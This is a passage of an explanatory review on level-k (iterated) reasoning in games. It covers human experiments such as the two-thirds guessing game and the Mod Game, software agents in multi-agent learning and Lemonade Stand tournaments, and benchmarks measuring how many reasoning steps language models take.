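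Gill and Prowse treat choices of 100 separately and assume that most other choices are close to what the player's level implies, with occasional large errors. A normal distribution, which makes large errors much rarer, fitted significantly less well. The change in the average from the first round to the last would by itself imply that students took about 0.7 steps per round in the all-high groups and 0.5 in the all-low groups. The estimates of 1.97 and 1.63 therefore depend on separating the choices players intended from those they made.

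These estimates also depend on every player using some form of level-k reasoning, since the model contains no other type. Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2015), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Inferring Player Strategy Types*, tested that assumption with a web experiment. They estimate that only about 25 per cent of players could be using a strategy with a fixed number of steps. A guess of 22 can come from two careful steps of reasoning or from a hunch that the answer will be fairly low. An average level of 1.6 is a useful summary of how fast people move down from the previous round's average, but it doesn't prove that most of them think in steps.

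The students seem to have simplified the problem by ignoring how their own number affects the average. Accounting for that effect lowers the best reply to two guesses of 30 from 21 to 18.3, but when Gill and Prowse included it in the model, the model fitted the students' choices significantly less well.

The students would have earned more by reasoning further. Gill and Prowse simulated the winnings of players at different levels over rounds 2 to 10, when the average player earned $18. In an all-high group, level 1 would earn $14.00, level 2 $19.14, level 3 $21.96 and level 4 $22.59. In every kind of group, the highest earners were level 3, level 4 and players who moved from one to the other. Hardly any students stayed at level 3 or 4 throughout.

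High-ability students also adjusted their level to the ability of their group, averaging 0.21 levels higher in all-high groups than in mixed groups, a statistically significant difference. Low-ability students showed no significant adjustment. At least some high-ability students in mixed groups could therefore probably have taken more steps of reasoning than they did, since players who expect the others to take few steps have no reason to take many themselves.

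Gill and Prowse also gave 270 of the students personality questionnaires. More agreeable and emotionally stable students made lower guesses and used higher levels. A one-standard-deviation increase in a combined measure of the two traits lowered a student's average guess by 1.2, compared with 2.2 for the same increase in ability-test score. Agreeableness may help because agreeable people tend to understand other people's thoughts better, a link Gill and Prowse take from earlier psychological research.

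### Following the numbers or reconsidering the players

A player may guess lower in the next round because the anchor has moved or because the player has changed their view of how deeply the others reason. *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games*, by Teck-Hua Ho, So Eun Park and Xuanming Su, calls the first adaptive learning and the second sophisticated learning, and tests for each separately.

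Suppose that a player in the two-thirds game guesses 33.3 in the first round, which is level 1, and then sees an average of 30. The player could make any of these guesses in the second round:

| | Stays at level 1 | Moves to level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor stays at 50 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| Anchor moves to 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 |

A player who only moves the anchor guesses 20, and one who only raises their level guesses 22.2. With a little random error, a single guess isn't enough to tell these players apart. Researchers need a series of rounds and a model that allows for both kinds of learning.

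Park (2014), in *Essays on Bounded Rationality in Games and Markets*, describes an earlier version in which levels need not be whole numbers. With an anchor of 50, a guess of 27 is level 1.52, so every guess can be read directly as a level. If neither the anchor nor the levels can change, this is an ordinary level-k model with fractional levels. Allowing the anchor, the levels or both to change gives the other three cells of the table. The full version, in which both can change, described people's choices in guessing games better than any of the restricted versions.

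The later paper applies the model to existing data from three kinds of game:

| Game | Moving anchor | Changing beliefs about levels |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | Significant | Significant |
| Cournot competition | Significant | Not significant |
| Private-value auction | Not significant | Significant |

In the Cournot data, the firms' changes in output show no significant sign that they revised their beliefs about how deeply their rivals reason. They may have just responded to recent output, like Theocharis's firms in the previous section. In a private-value auction, where each bidder knows their own value for the item but not anyone else's, the bidders did revise their beliefs about one another's levels, while the anchor had no significant effect.

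The guessing-game result qualifies Nagel's finding that players steadily reason two steps. The moving anchor matters, but players' levels also change, as they do in Gill and Prowse's estimates. The other two results suggest that this pattern may not hold in other games. Park also ran a new experiment with a price-matching game and again needed both kinds of learning to predict the choices.

Park's model always ends at the choice that remains when players keep ruling out bad options, which in the guessing game is 0. In some games, no single choice remains, because every option is the best reply to something the other players might do.

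### Chasing one another around a circle

Frey and Goldstone (2013) studied a game of this kind, the Mod Game, in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*. Each player picks one of 24 numbers arranged in a circle and scores a point for every other player whose number is exactly one lower. For example, 3 beats only 2, and 1 beats only 24.

With three numbers instead of 24, the game would work like rock-paper-scissors. If everyone had shown scissors in the last round, a level-1 player would show rock, but so would a level-4 or level-7 player, and an observer couldn't tell their levels apart. With 24 numbers, the choices repeat only after 24 levels.

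Frey and Goldstone report that 123 psychology students at Indiana University took part in 22 groups of two to ten, although the group sizes in their table add up to 122. Each group played 200 rounds, with six seconds per decision, and saw everyone's choices and scores after each round. The students earned 10 cents a point in 20 randomly chosen rounds. In 12 of the groups, players scored by being one lower instead of one higher, and Frey and Goldstone reversed those choices before combining the results.

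The only equilibrium for groups of these sizes is for everybody to choose at random. Most groups of students instead bunched together and moved around the circle in the scoring direction. They advanced 4.7 numbers per round on average, going all the way around about every five rounds. Players also tended to keep their speed. In 53 per cent of cases, a player's advance was within two numbers of their advance in the previous round.

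This was profitable because a player scores only when someone else chooses the number just below theirs. The students earned $1.33 on average. If everyone had chosen at random, students in groups of these sizes would have earned about 48 cents each.

The groups also sped up. In Frey and Goldstone's regression, which allows for differences between players and between groups, the advance grew by 0.0085 numbers per round, or 1.7 over the session (p < 0.001). But players did not speed up steadily, since 49 per cent of their changes in speed were slowdowns.

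Not every group behaved this way. Two looked much like random players. Two others bunched together but moved much faster than the rest, and one of these groups sped up until it seemed to be going backwards, because an advance of 20 around a circle of 24 looks the same as a retreat of 4. Some groups settled at one speed and others kept accelerating, so Frey and Goldstone make no strong claim about what would happen in a longer game.

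They also discarded every session in which someone repeated the same number for at least 25 rounds, which removed 45 of the 167 people. With those sessions included, the average advance is about 4 instead of 4.7, and it still rises significantly.

### How many steps is an advance of 4.7?

Frey and Goldstone conclude that the students took 2.35 steps of reasoning. They assume that a level-0 player repeats their last number and that each additional level moves the choice two numbers ahead, so they divide 4.7 by two. Dividing the rise of 1.7 by two gives 0.85 steps. Both figures fit other experiments, including the average of 1.5 steps that Camerer and colleagues found across many games.

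But the rules of the game suggest that each level of reasoning adds one to the number a player chooses. If everyone is on 10 and a level-1 player expects them to stay there, the best reply is 11. A level-2 player expects 11 and chooses 12. An advance of 4.7 then means nearly five levels, and the rise over the session is 1.7 levels, well above what other experiments find.

Hops of two do arise when players start on neighbouring numbers. Suppose that A was on 10 in the last round and B on 11:

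| Level of both players | A's choice | B's choice | Average advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 13 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 | 4 |

From level 0 to level 1, A moves up two numbers because B is already one ahead. B stays at 11, which already beats 10. At the next level, B moves and A stays. Each player moves two numbers at every other level, so the players still advance an average of one number per level. These two-number moves therefore can't justify dividing the average by two.

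The estimated depth changes again with a different anchor. After 50 rounds of circling, a player might assume that the others will keep moving at the same speed rather than stay where they are. If the group has been advancing by five numbers a round, a level-1 player advances by six. If everyone reasoned this way, the group would speed up by one number every round. Its speed actually rose by less than one hundredth of a number per round, so on this measure the students were barely above level 0.

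The same choices can therefore count as nearly five steps, 2.35 steps or almost none. Frey and Goldstone find it difficult to defend the assumption that level 0 repeats its last number, and they doubt that anyone worked through a chain of reasoning in six seconds. They suggest that the students used the circle as a shortcut. A player could choose by eye how far to jump, then slightly lengthen or shorten the next jump depending on what would have worked in the last round.

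Frey and Goldstone have a better argument for a limit on reasoning than the division by two. Players could have learned to follow their group at any speed, yet they chose advances of 1 to 11 three times as often as advances of 13 to 23. Frey and Goldstone think people who reason only a few steps ahead would play this way. But a group that starts slowly and makes small adjustments in both directions might also stay slow for 200 rounds. The experiment clearly shows that people can keep chasing one another without settling into equilibrium, but it is much weaker evidence of how many steps they think ahead.

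### Do larger groups take fewer steps?

Ho and colleagues illustrate the guessing game with developers choosing sites for resorts along the coast of a long, thin country. An airport will be built at the average position of all the resorts and some natural attractions at the northern tip, and the developer closest to it gets a bonus. In equilibrium, everyone builds at the northern tip however many developers there are, so group size can only affect how people approach the equilibrium.

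Ho and colleagues compared groups of three with groups of seven over ten rounds. The larger groups chose numbers closer to the equilibrium. If people in larger groups took fewer steps of reasoning and nothing else changed, their numbers would have been farther from it.

The effect of a player's own number can't explain this result, because it makes the best replies fall faster in smaller groups.

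Mistakes could explain it, because one high guess raises the average more in a smaller group. Suppose everyone guesses 10 except one player, who guesses 100. In a group of three, the average is 40, and a level-1 player guesses 28 in the next round. In a group of seven, the average is 22.9, and a level-1 player guesses 16. The larger group stays closer to the equilibrium of 0 even though everyone reasons at the same level. Distance from equilibrium is therefore a poor measure of reasoning depth when groups differ in size.

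Comparing separate experiments doesn't help much either. People took about two steps in Nagel's groups of 15 to 18 and between 1.5 and 2 in Gill and Prowse's groups of three, which is the opposite order from what we might expect if larger groups took far fewer steps. But the experiments used different multipliers, numbers of rounds and methods of estimating levels, and these differences could easily hide a modest effect of group size.

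The Mod Game allows a more direct test because people played the same game in groups of different sizes. Frey and Goldstone found no significant effect of group size on speed (p = 0.113). They estimated that each extra member made a group faster by 0.24 numbers per round, so a group of ten would be 1.9 numbers per round faster than a pair. That difference is slightly larger than the total increase in speed over 200 rounds, so the effect could be substantial even though it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

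A rough 95 per cent range for the effect of each extra member, calculated from the p-value, runs from 0.06 numbers slower to 0.53 faster. Nearly all of that range is on the faster side, but the estimate may depend heavily on the two unusually fast groups, which had seven and nine members. It also treats speed as a straight scale although the numbers form a circle. When Frey and Goldstone repeated the analysis with the circle cut at three other points, the effect of group size was positive once and negative twice, and never significant.

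Of these experiments, only Chan's on the dirty-faces game supports the idea that people take fewer steps of reasoning in larger groups. In that experiment, groups of three did worse than pairs on two-step problems.

Players in the dirty-faces game have to reason about particular people, and this difference from the other two games may matter here. In the Mod Game and the guessing game, it doesn't matter who chooses which number, so players can avoid most of the work of assigning a level to each of the others. These two games are therefore a poor test of Dai and colleagues' explanation for low levels.

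Their prediction also concerns the change from two players to three or more, for which there is very little evidence. Only three of the 22 Mod Game groups were pairs. Gill and Prowse avoided groups of two because a player in a pair can't lose by choosing 0.

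## What do software agents gain from reasoning one level deeper?

Researchers can set a software agent's level of reasoning and measure how an extra level changes its payoff, whereas they can only infer how deeply people reason. An extra level usually raises the agent's payoff if it puts the agent one step ahead of the others, but reasoning further than that often lowers it.

### Learning the payoffs while predicting the others

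Dai and colleagues designed R2-B2 for agents that don't know their payoffs in advance and have to learn them by playing. In each round, an agent at level 1 or above takes four steps:

1. It estimates its payoff for every combination of its own and the others' actions, on the assumption that similar actions lead to similar payoffs. Each estimate has a margin of uncertainty.
2. It gives each combination an optimistic score, which is the estimate plus a multiple of the uncertainty.
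3. It predicts what the others will do.
4. It picks the action with the highest score against that prediction, observes the result and updates its estimates.

Suppose one combination has an estimated payoff of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another has an estimate of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3. If the agent adds twice the uncertainty to each estimate, the scores are 0.8 and 1.1, so it favours the second. The agent learns more from trying the second combination, even if the payoff is poor.

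The third step depends on the agent's level. A level-1 agent averages its scores over the known probabilities of its level-0 opponents' actions. A level-2 agent computes the highest-scoring action for a level-1 opponent and responds to that action. This requires the payoffs the opponent has seen, so the algorithm assumes every agent can observe everyone's past actions and payoffs. A level-0 agent makes no prediction. It can choose at random or use a learning method such as GP-MW, which favours actions that would have done well against the others' past play.

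Dai and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single action that turned out best, if the others had made the same moves. If an agent earned 62 points over 100 rounds and its best single action would have earned 70, its regret is 8, or 0.08 per round. An algorithm achieves "no regret" if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

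They prove that an agent exactly one level above its opponent very probably has a regret of at most

√(C × T × β × γ).

T is the number of rounds, and C depends on how noisy the payoffs are. The factor β grows slowly with the number of actions and rounds, and γ is the most information T rounds can reveal about the payoffs. For common types of payoff function, the whole expression grows more slowly than T, so the agent's average regret per round approaches zero. Against a level-0 opponent, the bound applies only to expected regret, because the agent can't know which action the opponent will randomly choose.

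The guarantee comes from reasoning one level deeper than the opponent, and the agent's own level doesn't appear in the formula. A level-5 agent facing a level-4 opponent therefore has the same guarantee as a level-2 agent facing a level-1 opponent, although it has to do more calculation.

Dai and colleagues conclude that an agent achieves no regret faster this way than by using GP-MW at level 0. The upper limit on regret for GP-MW has a term of the same form, plus two others. Those two grow more slowly than the shared term, so the difference between the limits matters less as the game gets longer. Because both formulas are upper limits, they don't prove that a level-0 agent will have more regret in practice.

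Dai and colleagues prove the same limits for games with three or more agents, where a level-2 agent faces opponents at levels 0 and 1. The agent must know each opponent's level, which becomes harder as the number of possible combinations of levels grows.

### When an agent misjudges the others

In tests with two agents and randomly generated payoffs, an agent reasoning one level above its opponent did better than it did at level 0, whether the agents' interests were identical, opposed or unrelated.

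The tests also covered agents that were wrong about their opponent. Against a level-0 opponent, level 1 did best. Levels 2 and 3 did worse because they prepared for a move that the opponent had no special reason to make. They still beat level 0, and Dai and colleagues suggest that they had at least learned to avoid actions that do badly whatever the opponent does. A level-1 agent that was wrong about its opponent's level-0 rule lost only a little.

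When the agents' interests are opposed, a level-2 agent facing a level-3 opponent does much worse than a level-1 agent facing a level-2 opponent. Both underestimate the opponent by two levels, but the level-1 agent prepares for a range of moves, while the level-2 agent prepares for a single move that the opponent probably won't make. When the agents have identical payoffs, underestimating a partner does no harm, because the agent shares the benefit of its partner's better choices.

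Dai and colleagues also ran games with three agents. In one type, an adversary played against two partners with identical payoffs, and whatever the adversary gained, each partner lost. The adversary did better when it reasoned at a higher level than both partners. The partners did better when at least one of them reasoned at a higher level than the adversary, so one deep reasoner could help a partner who reasoned less deeply. They did better still when both reasoned at a higher level than the adversary.

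The game with two predators and a prey shows a similar effect. The prey earns points for staying away from the predators and loses points for leaving the playing area, while the predators earn points for being close to the prey inside the area. When all three searched at random, the prey kept leaving the area and the predators earned almost nothing. At level 1, the prey learned to stay inside, which also helped the predators. The predators earned more when one of them reasoned at level 2 and still more when both did, while the prey's score hardly changed.

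Some of these gains come from learning rather than from predicting other agents. Leaving the area is a bad move whatever the predators do, so the prey could learn to avoid it from its own results alone. Because the level-0 agents in this game learned nothing, moving up to level 1 added both learning and prediction. The two level-2 predators also modeled each other incorrectly, since a level-2 agent assumes that everyone else is at level 0 or 1. They still did well, probably because they had the same goal.

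### Choosing a level for a tournament

In these experiments, the researchers assigned every agent its level, but someone who enters an agent in a tournament has to guess how the other entries will play.

Several such tournaments have used the Lemonade Stand Game. Three sellers work on a circular island with 12 beaches, arranged like the numbers on a clock. In each of 100 rounds, every seller picks a beach without knowing the others' choices. A seller's payoff is the sum of the distances to the nearest seller on each side, and the three payoffs always add up to 24. Sellers who space themselves evenly earn 8 each. If two share a beach, they earn 6 each and the third earns 12. If two are on opposite beaches, they earn 18 between them, and the third earns 6 wherever it goes. Two sellers can therefore profit at the third's expense by choosing opposite beaches, but they have to coordinate without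 communicating.

*Using Iterated Reasoning to Predict Opponent Strategies* (Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues, 2011) builds its levels of reasoning up from a level-0 seller, which stays where it is with some probability and otherwise moves to a random beach.

A level-1 seller heads for the beach opposite whichever seller stays put more often. If one seller never moves and the other moves at random, a seller that is a beaches away from the stationary one can expect to earn

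6 + a − a²/12.

This gives 6.92 on the next beach, 8.25 three beaches away and 9 on the opposite side.

A level-2 seller facing two level-1 sellers stays put. Each level-1 seller sees the other moving around, so both come to prefer the beach opposite the level-2 seller. If they both go there, they earn 6 each and the level-2 seller earns 12. Because it stays put, a level-2 seller looks much like a level-0 seller that never moves, and another level-2 seller would mistake it for one. At higher levels, sellers stay put for increasingly long periods as they try to outlast the others.

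Wunder and colleagues used this ladder to classify the entries in the 2009 and 2010 tournaments. They played each entry against idealised sellers from every level, and assigned it the level whose results were most similar to its own. They then reran both tournaments with two agents of their own, one at level 1 and one very patient agent at level 2.

| | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries at level 0 | 5 | 0 |
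| Entries at level 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Entries at level 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Best entry's score | 8.56 | 8.25 |
| Added level-1 agent | 8.72 (1st of 10) | 7.80 (10th of 11) |
| Added level-2 agent | 8.10 (5th of 10) | 8.30 (1st of 11) |

In 2009, when most entries were at level 0, the level-1 agent won and the level-2 agent finished in the middle. A year later, every entry was at level 2 and the level-1 agent came second to last. Wunder and colleagues conclude that an agent should reason just beyond the average level of its opponents. They add that this level is hard to guess without seeing the other entries.

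The 2010 result doesn't fit that conclusion perfectly, because the winner was on the same level as the entries it beat and differed from them in patience. Wunder and colleagues also measured how long each level-2 seller stayed in a poor position before moving, and the four most patient sellers took the first four places.

An agent can be measured at a high level without reasoning in levels. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2010) describes TeamUP, an agent that looks for an ally. TeamUP scores each opponent on how closely it resembles a "leader", which stays put, or a "follower", which responds to another seller's last move. It then learns from experience which role to play. TeamUP came first when Munoz de Cote and colleagues added it to the 2009 tournament. It was also the best of the 2010 entries, and Wunder and colleagues placed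 it at level 2.

### Fixing the level assignment

The 2011 tournament gave each beach one, two or three customers at random, so the sellers faced a new problem in every game. In *A Framework for Modeling Population Strategies by Depth of Reasoning*, Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues (2012) had a level-k seller assume that one opponent was at level k − 1 and the other at level k − 2. Since the two opponents have the same role, this leaves one way to reason at each level.

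Allowing for a less sophisticated opponent can help a player choose between moves that otherwise look equally good. Suppose three players each pick 1, 2 or 3. Each earns the number they chose, divided by the number of players who chose it, plus the distance to the nearest other player's number. A level-1 player picks 3. A level-2 player who expects both opponents to pick 3 earns 3 points from either 1 or 2. But if one opponent is at level 0 and chooses at random, while the other still picks 3, then 2 is the safer choice because it earns 2.33 on average, compared with 1.83 for 1.

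Wunder and colleagues entered an agent based on this approach and won. Their agent scored 50.4 points per round, against 49.0 for the runner-up and an average of about 48. Most of the eight entries opened at level 1 or below, so level 2 was the best opening level in this tournament, and level 3 did worse.

Sellers often settle into their final positions within a few rounds, so an agent has little time to learn its opponents' levels during the game and benefits from a good estimate before play starts. If another seller competes for the same beach, the agent also has to decide how long to hold out for a better position. Wunder and colleagues' agent weighs what it has lost so far by staying against what it could gain if the other seller gives way. Their results suggest that level and patience both help predict the final score, though eight entries are too few to separate the two effects reliably.

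### Simulated players of the Mod Game

Simulations can also test how much reasoning it takes to reproduce human behaviour. In *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulate the game in which people chased one another around a circle of 24 numbers. They classify their agents by order of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. An order-0 agent learns which number the others are most likely to choose and picks the next one up, so it counts as level 1 here. An order-1 agent corresponds to level 2, and so on.

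An agent of order 3 makes four predictions of what the others will do, one for each order from 0 to 3, and learns which works best. It models one typical opponent and assumes that most of the group will act the same way, rather than assigning a level to each opponent. A larger group therefore doesn't give it more possibilities to consider.

De Weerd and colleagues ran the game for 100 rounds with groups of five agents of the same order. They replaced 9 per cent of the choices with random ones, because people in the original experiment had let the computer choose that often. Order-0 agents moved up one number per round, order-1 agents one or two, order-2 agents up to three, and order-3 agents up to four. People most often moved up by zero to four numbers and tended to keep a steady speed. Order-2 and order-3 agents matched this behaviour better than order-0 and order-1 agents did. De Weerd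 and colleagues suggest that people may reason more deeply in a long repeated game than in the short games of earlier studies.

But these agents don't explicitly remember how the group has been moving. People who expect the group to keep moving at the same speed need much less reasoning to make the same jumps.

The simulations show how agents of each order move, but they don't measure how much an agent gains from an extra order. In earlier simulations of competitive games such as rock-paper-scissors, de Weerd and colleagues found that order 2 gave agents a large advantage, while order 4 added nothing more. They report that order 4 may still help in negotiations, where the agents have some interests in common. In other simulations of negotiation, de Weerd found that theory of mind helped more when visible features of the environment kept changing, because agents without it had more trouble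 predicting the others.

### Negotiating with people

Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, tested software agents against people in a three-player negotiation. Each player has a set of coloured chips and spends them to move towards a goal on a board of coloured squares. Two proposers each offer to exchange chips with a third player, the responder, who can accept at most one offer. The proposers can see the responder's chips but not each other's. The players changed partners and did another task between rounds, so they would treat each round as a separate game.

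Ficici and Pfeffer built four models of a human proposer, each with more reasoning than the one before, and used the first three in two kinds of agent. One kind imitated people by making the offer that was most likely under its model. The other used its model to predict the rival proposer's offer and then made the offer with the highest expected gain for itself, so it reasoned one step beyond its model of the rival. The table shows how well each model predicted human offers and how many points the agents gained against new people.

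| What the modelled proposer thinks about | Typical probability given to the actual offer | Points gained by imitating | Points gained by best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own options | 5.0% | 574 | 1,427 |
| The responder | 5.8% | 1,325 | 1,575 |
| The responder and the rival | 6.4% | 1,739 | 1,531 |
| Also what the rival thinks about it | 6.4% | – | – |

Random guessing would give the actual offer a probability of 2.4 per cent. The first two additions improved the predictions significantly, but the third did not. People in the same role gained 1,693 points, about as many as the best imitator.

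The computation also grows exponentially with each extra level. A proposer that models its rival has to consider up to 175 sets of chips the rival might hold, usually with 40 to 60 kinds of offer for each. At the next level, it also has to simulate the rival doing the same calculation about it in each case. Training their most complex model separately would have taken too much computation, so Ficici and Pfeffer gave it the settings of a simpler one, and it might have done slightly better with its own training.

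The best-response agents did worse than the best imitator because their model of the responder overestimated how often people would accept a selfish offer, which made the agents too aggressive. Responders accepted about 26 of the best imitator's 45 offers, but only 15 from the most successful best-response agent. An extra step of reasoning can therefore lose points if the model it relies on is slightly wrong.

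### Recursive reasoning in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy, a rule for choosing actions, through trial and error. Wen, Yang and Wang (2019) extend this to agents that reason at any level in *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning*. Their earlier method, PR2, stopped at level 1. Their new method, GR2, has two versions, one based on the standard level-k rule and the other on the cognitive hierarchy. Neither has to search through different level assignments.

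GR2 did better than other methods of modelling opponents in simple games and in a task where several agents had to coordinate their movements. Its formulas work for any number of agents, but the proof that learning converges covers only two. Wen and colleagues show that if the agents don't randomise, once one level reaches an equilibrium, all higher levels play it too, so further reasoning gains them nothing.

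They also derive a stronger result, that higher levels in their framework never do worse than lower ones. This doesn't extend to every group of opponents, since the level-1 agent beat the level-2 agent in the Lemonade Stand Game in 2009.

A more recent method uses levels to coordinate the learning process itself. Agents that learn together usually all update their policies at the same time. Each responds to the others' old policies, which are already out of date when the update is complete. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as level 1. At level 2, each agent goes back to its old policy and works out its update again, this time in response to the others' level-1 updates. Higher levels repeat the process:

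new policy at level k = old policy + step size × the direction that improves the payoff against the others' policies at level k − 1.

At every level, an agent takes only one step from the same previous policy. At a higher level, the direction of that step fits better with what the other agents are about to do.

In the earlier Cournot example, suppose four firms each produce 2 units and the equilibrium is 2.4 units each. If a firm produces q and the others together produce Q, its profit rises at a rate of 12 − 2q − Q per extra unit, which is 2 at the start. With a step size of 0.1, a level-1 firm therefore raises its output to 2.2. A level-2 firm expects the others to produce 2.2 each, so the rate falls to 1.4 and the firm raises its output only to 2.14. The table gives each firm's output after one update.

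| Step size | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Very high level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| 0.3 | 2.60 | 2.06 | 2.55 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 3.75 | Never settles |

With the smallest step, deeper reasoning makes the firms slightly more cautious and slows them down. With a step of 0.3, level 1 overshoots and a very high level comes closest to equilibrium, but level 2 is farther from it than level 1. With a step of 0.5, the levels swing more and more widely, as they did under the ordinary level-k rule.

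In this example, the levels settle if the step size is below 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of firms. The limit is one third for four firms and one ninth for ten. Reddi and colleagues prove a general condition of the same form that also depends on how strongly the agents affect one another. Larger groups may therefore have to learn in smaller steps to benefit from deeper reasoning.

Reddi and colleagues added their method to three existing learning algorithms and improved on earlier results in simulated StarCraft II battles and robot-control tasks. Each level adds another round of calculation but requires no extra games, because the agents reuse data they have already collected. The agents also have access to one another's policies during training, so they don't have to guess how deeply the others reason.

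## Do language-model agents stop at low levels too?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, language models often played at levels 0 to 2, but some correctly took nine or ten steps of reasoning when the instructions stated how deeply their opponents reasoned. In such tests, researchers describe the rules of a game to the model and ask for a move. Nobody sets the model's level in advance, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices, as they do with people.

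### Why a low guess can mislead

In the two-thirds guessing game, a guess near 0 can look like the result of many steps of reasoning when it almost certainly isn't. Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, guessed about 0.9 when each parameter was stored in four bits and 44.5 when each was stored in eight. Counted from 50, the first guess is almost level 10 and the second is level 0.3. Storing the parameters less precisely is unlikely to have made the model reason more deeply.

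The largest model in the same test, with 32 billion parameters, answered 44.44 almost every time. That also counts as level 0.3, but it is 100 × (2/3)², the highest guess left after two rounds of crossing out dominated guesses. The model may have done those two rounds correctly instead of using level-k reasoning.

A model may also already know the answer. Economists have written about this game for decades, so the model's training text probably includes the equilibrium of 0, which the model can repeat without working through any steps. Other well-known games have the same problem. Binchi Zhang and Atrisha Sarkar, in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite work by Nie and colleagues in which models did much worse when games with randomly drawn payoffs replaced the familiar ones.

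A high guess is ambiguous too, because a model that can reason deeply should still guess high if it expects its opponents to reason shallowly. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) asked five models to play 16 versions of the guessing game, 50 times each. Every game was one-shot, and the instructions described the opponents. The table shows the average guesses in three versions with a multiplier of two thirds. The cognitive reflection test consists of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong.

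| Model | 18 players, students | 24 players, low reflection scores | 24 players, high reflection scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 27.9 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 24.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 23.1 | 0.5 |

All five models guessed lower than Nagel's students, who averaged 36.7. But Gemini's average corresponds to level 1.7 against opponents with low scores and level 12 against those with high scores, so neither figure measures how deeply it can reason. The instructions also told each model that it had the same skills as its opponents, so it may have been imitating them as well as predicting them. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) finds that people adjust in a similar way, guessing lower against language models than against other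 people.

The two-player version removes this ambiguity, because a guess of 0 can't lose against any opponent, so expecting a shallow one is no reason to guess higher. Against a first-year student, the models' average guesses ranged from 18.7 to 26.0, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that none of the models recognised the dominant strategy.

The models' guesses also changed little when the number of players rose from two to 18, with first-year students as opponents in both cases. Four of the five average guesses changed by less than 1.2, while Llama's fell from 18.7 to 15.9. These one-shot results give no sign that the models reasoned less deeply in a larger group, though players in the guessing game only have to predict the average.

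To check whether the models were recalling a familiar game, Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote it as a television contest in which players put stones into a pot. Most results were similar, although Llama now averaged exactly 0 in ten of the 16 versions. So the models were not just reacting to familiar wording, but they could still have recognised the mathematics behind the story.

### One-shot games with a different answer for each level

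Zhang and Sarkar (August 2026) address both problems. They changed the games so that the well-known answers no longer applied, and they told the models how deeply their opponents reasoned. They also chose payoffs that give each level a different answer, up to level 10 in three two-player games and level 9 in a five-player game.

In one of the two-player games, each player names a number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points. A player earns a bonus of 24 points for naming a number exactly 2 below the opponent's, or 8 points for a number 1 below. A level-0 player names 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

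A model could get these answers right by subtracting 2 each time, without considering the payoffs. A shortcut like this fails in the five-player game. The players sit in a ring and each names a number from 1 to 20, again worth that many points. A player earns 10 extra points for naming a number exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, and 3 extra for naming one exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. The first four levels choose 20, 17, 14 and 11. A model that kept subtracting 3 would choose 8 at level 4, which pays 18 points, but the correct choice is 18, which pays 21.

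The models faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct answers were at levels 1 to 10. In a quarter of the tests, the instructions stated the opponents' level. In the rest, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. For the tests with past moves, the results are from the version with the fewest random errors in those moves.

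| Model | Two-player number game, level stated | Two-player number game, past moves | Five-player ring, level stated | Five-player ring, past moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 41.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 | 90.5 | 86.0 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 | 90.0 | 71.1 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 55.0 |

When told which level to use, Qwen and DeepSeek showed no sign of stopping early, and Gemma began to fail only at levels 9 and 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was usually one level short when the target was above level 4, and 99 per cent of its answers in the number game were within one level of the target. A player who is one level short chooses the same number as the opponent, so Sonnet seems to have stopped counting one step too soon. Its individual best responses were nearly all correct. However, above level 4 the instructions also switched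 from describing the opponent's thinking in words to giving the level as a number, and this change may have caused the error.

The ring has five players, but all the opponents are at the same level. A model therefore has only one level assignment to consider, and the test can't show how it would perform against opponents at different levels.

### When the better reply counts as a mistake

Accuracy in the two other games fell sharply when the models had to learn from past moves. In an auction where both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12 points, accuracy fell to between 10 and 18 per cent. It fell below 3 per cent in a game where two players each demand a share of 20 points. If the demands total more than 20, the player who demanded less gets 80 per cent of that demand and the other player gets nothing.

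These scores probably understate how well the models reasoned. Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves with random errors, but they counted an answer as correct only if it was the best response to the move the opponent would make without errors. Their formula for the errors makes it possible to work out what each answer would earn on average against the opponent's actual mix of moves:

| Opponent | Its most common move | Answer scored as correct | A better answer |
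|---|---|---|---|
| Level 9, number game | 52 (76% of moves) | 50, earning 68.3 | 70, earning 70.0 |
| Level 3, auction | 3 (63%) | 4, earning 5.0 | 5, earning 5.9 |
| Level 3, demand game | 17 (44%) | 16, earning 5.7 | 13, earning 9.4 |

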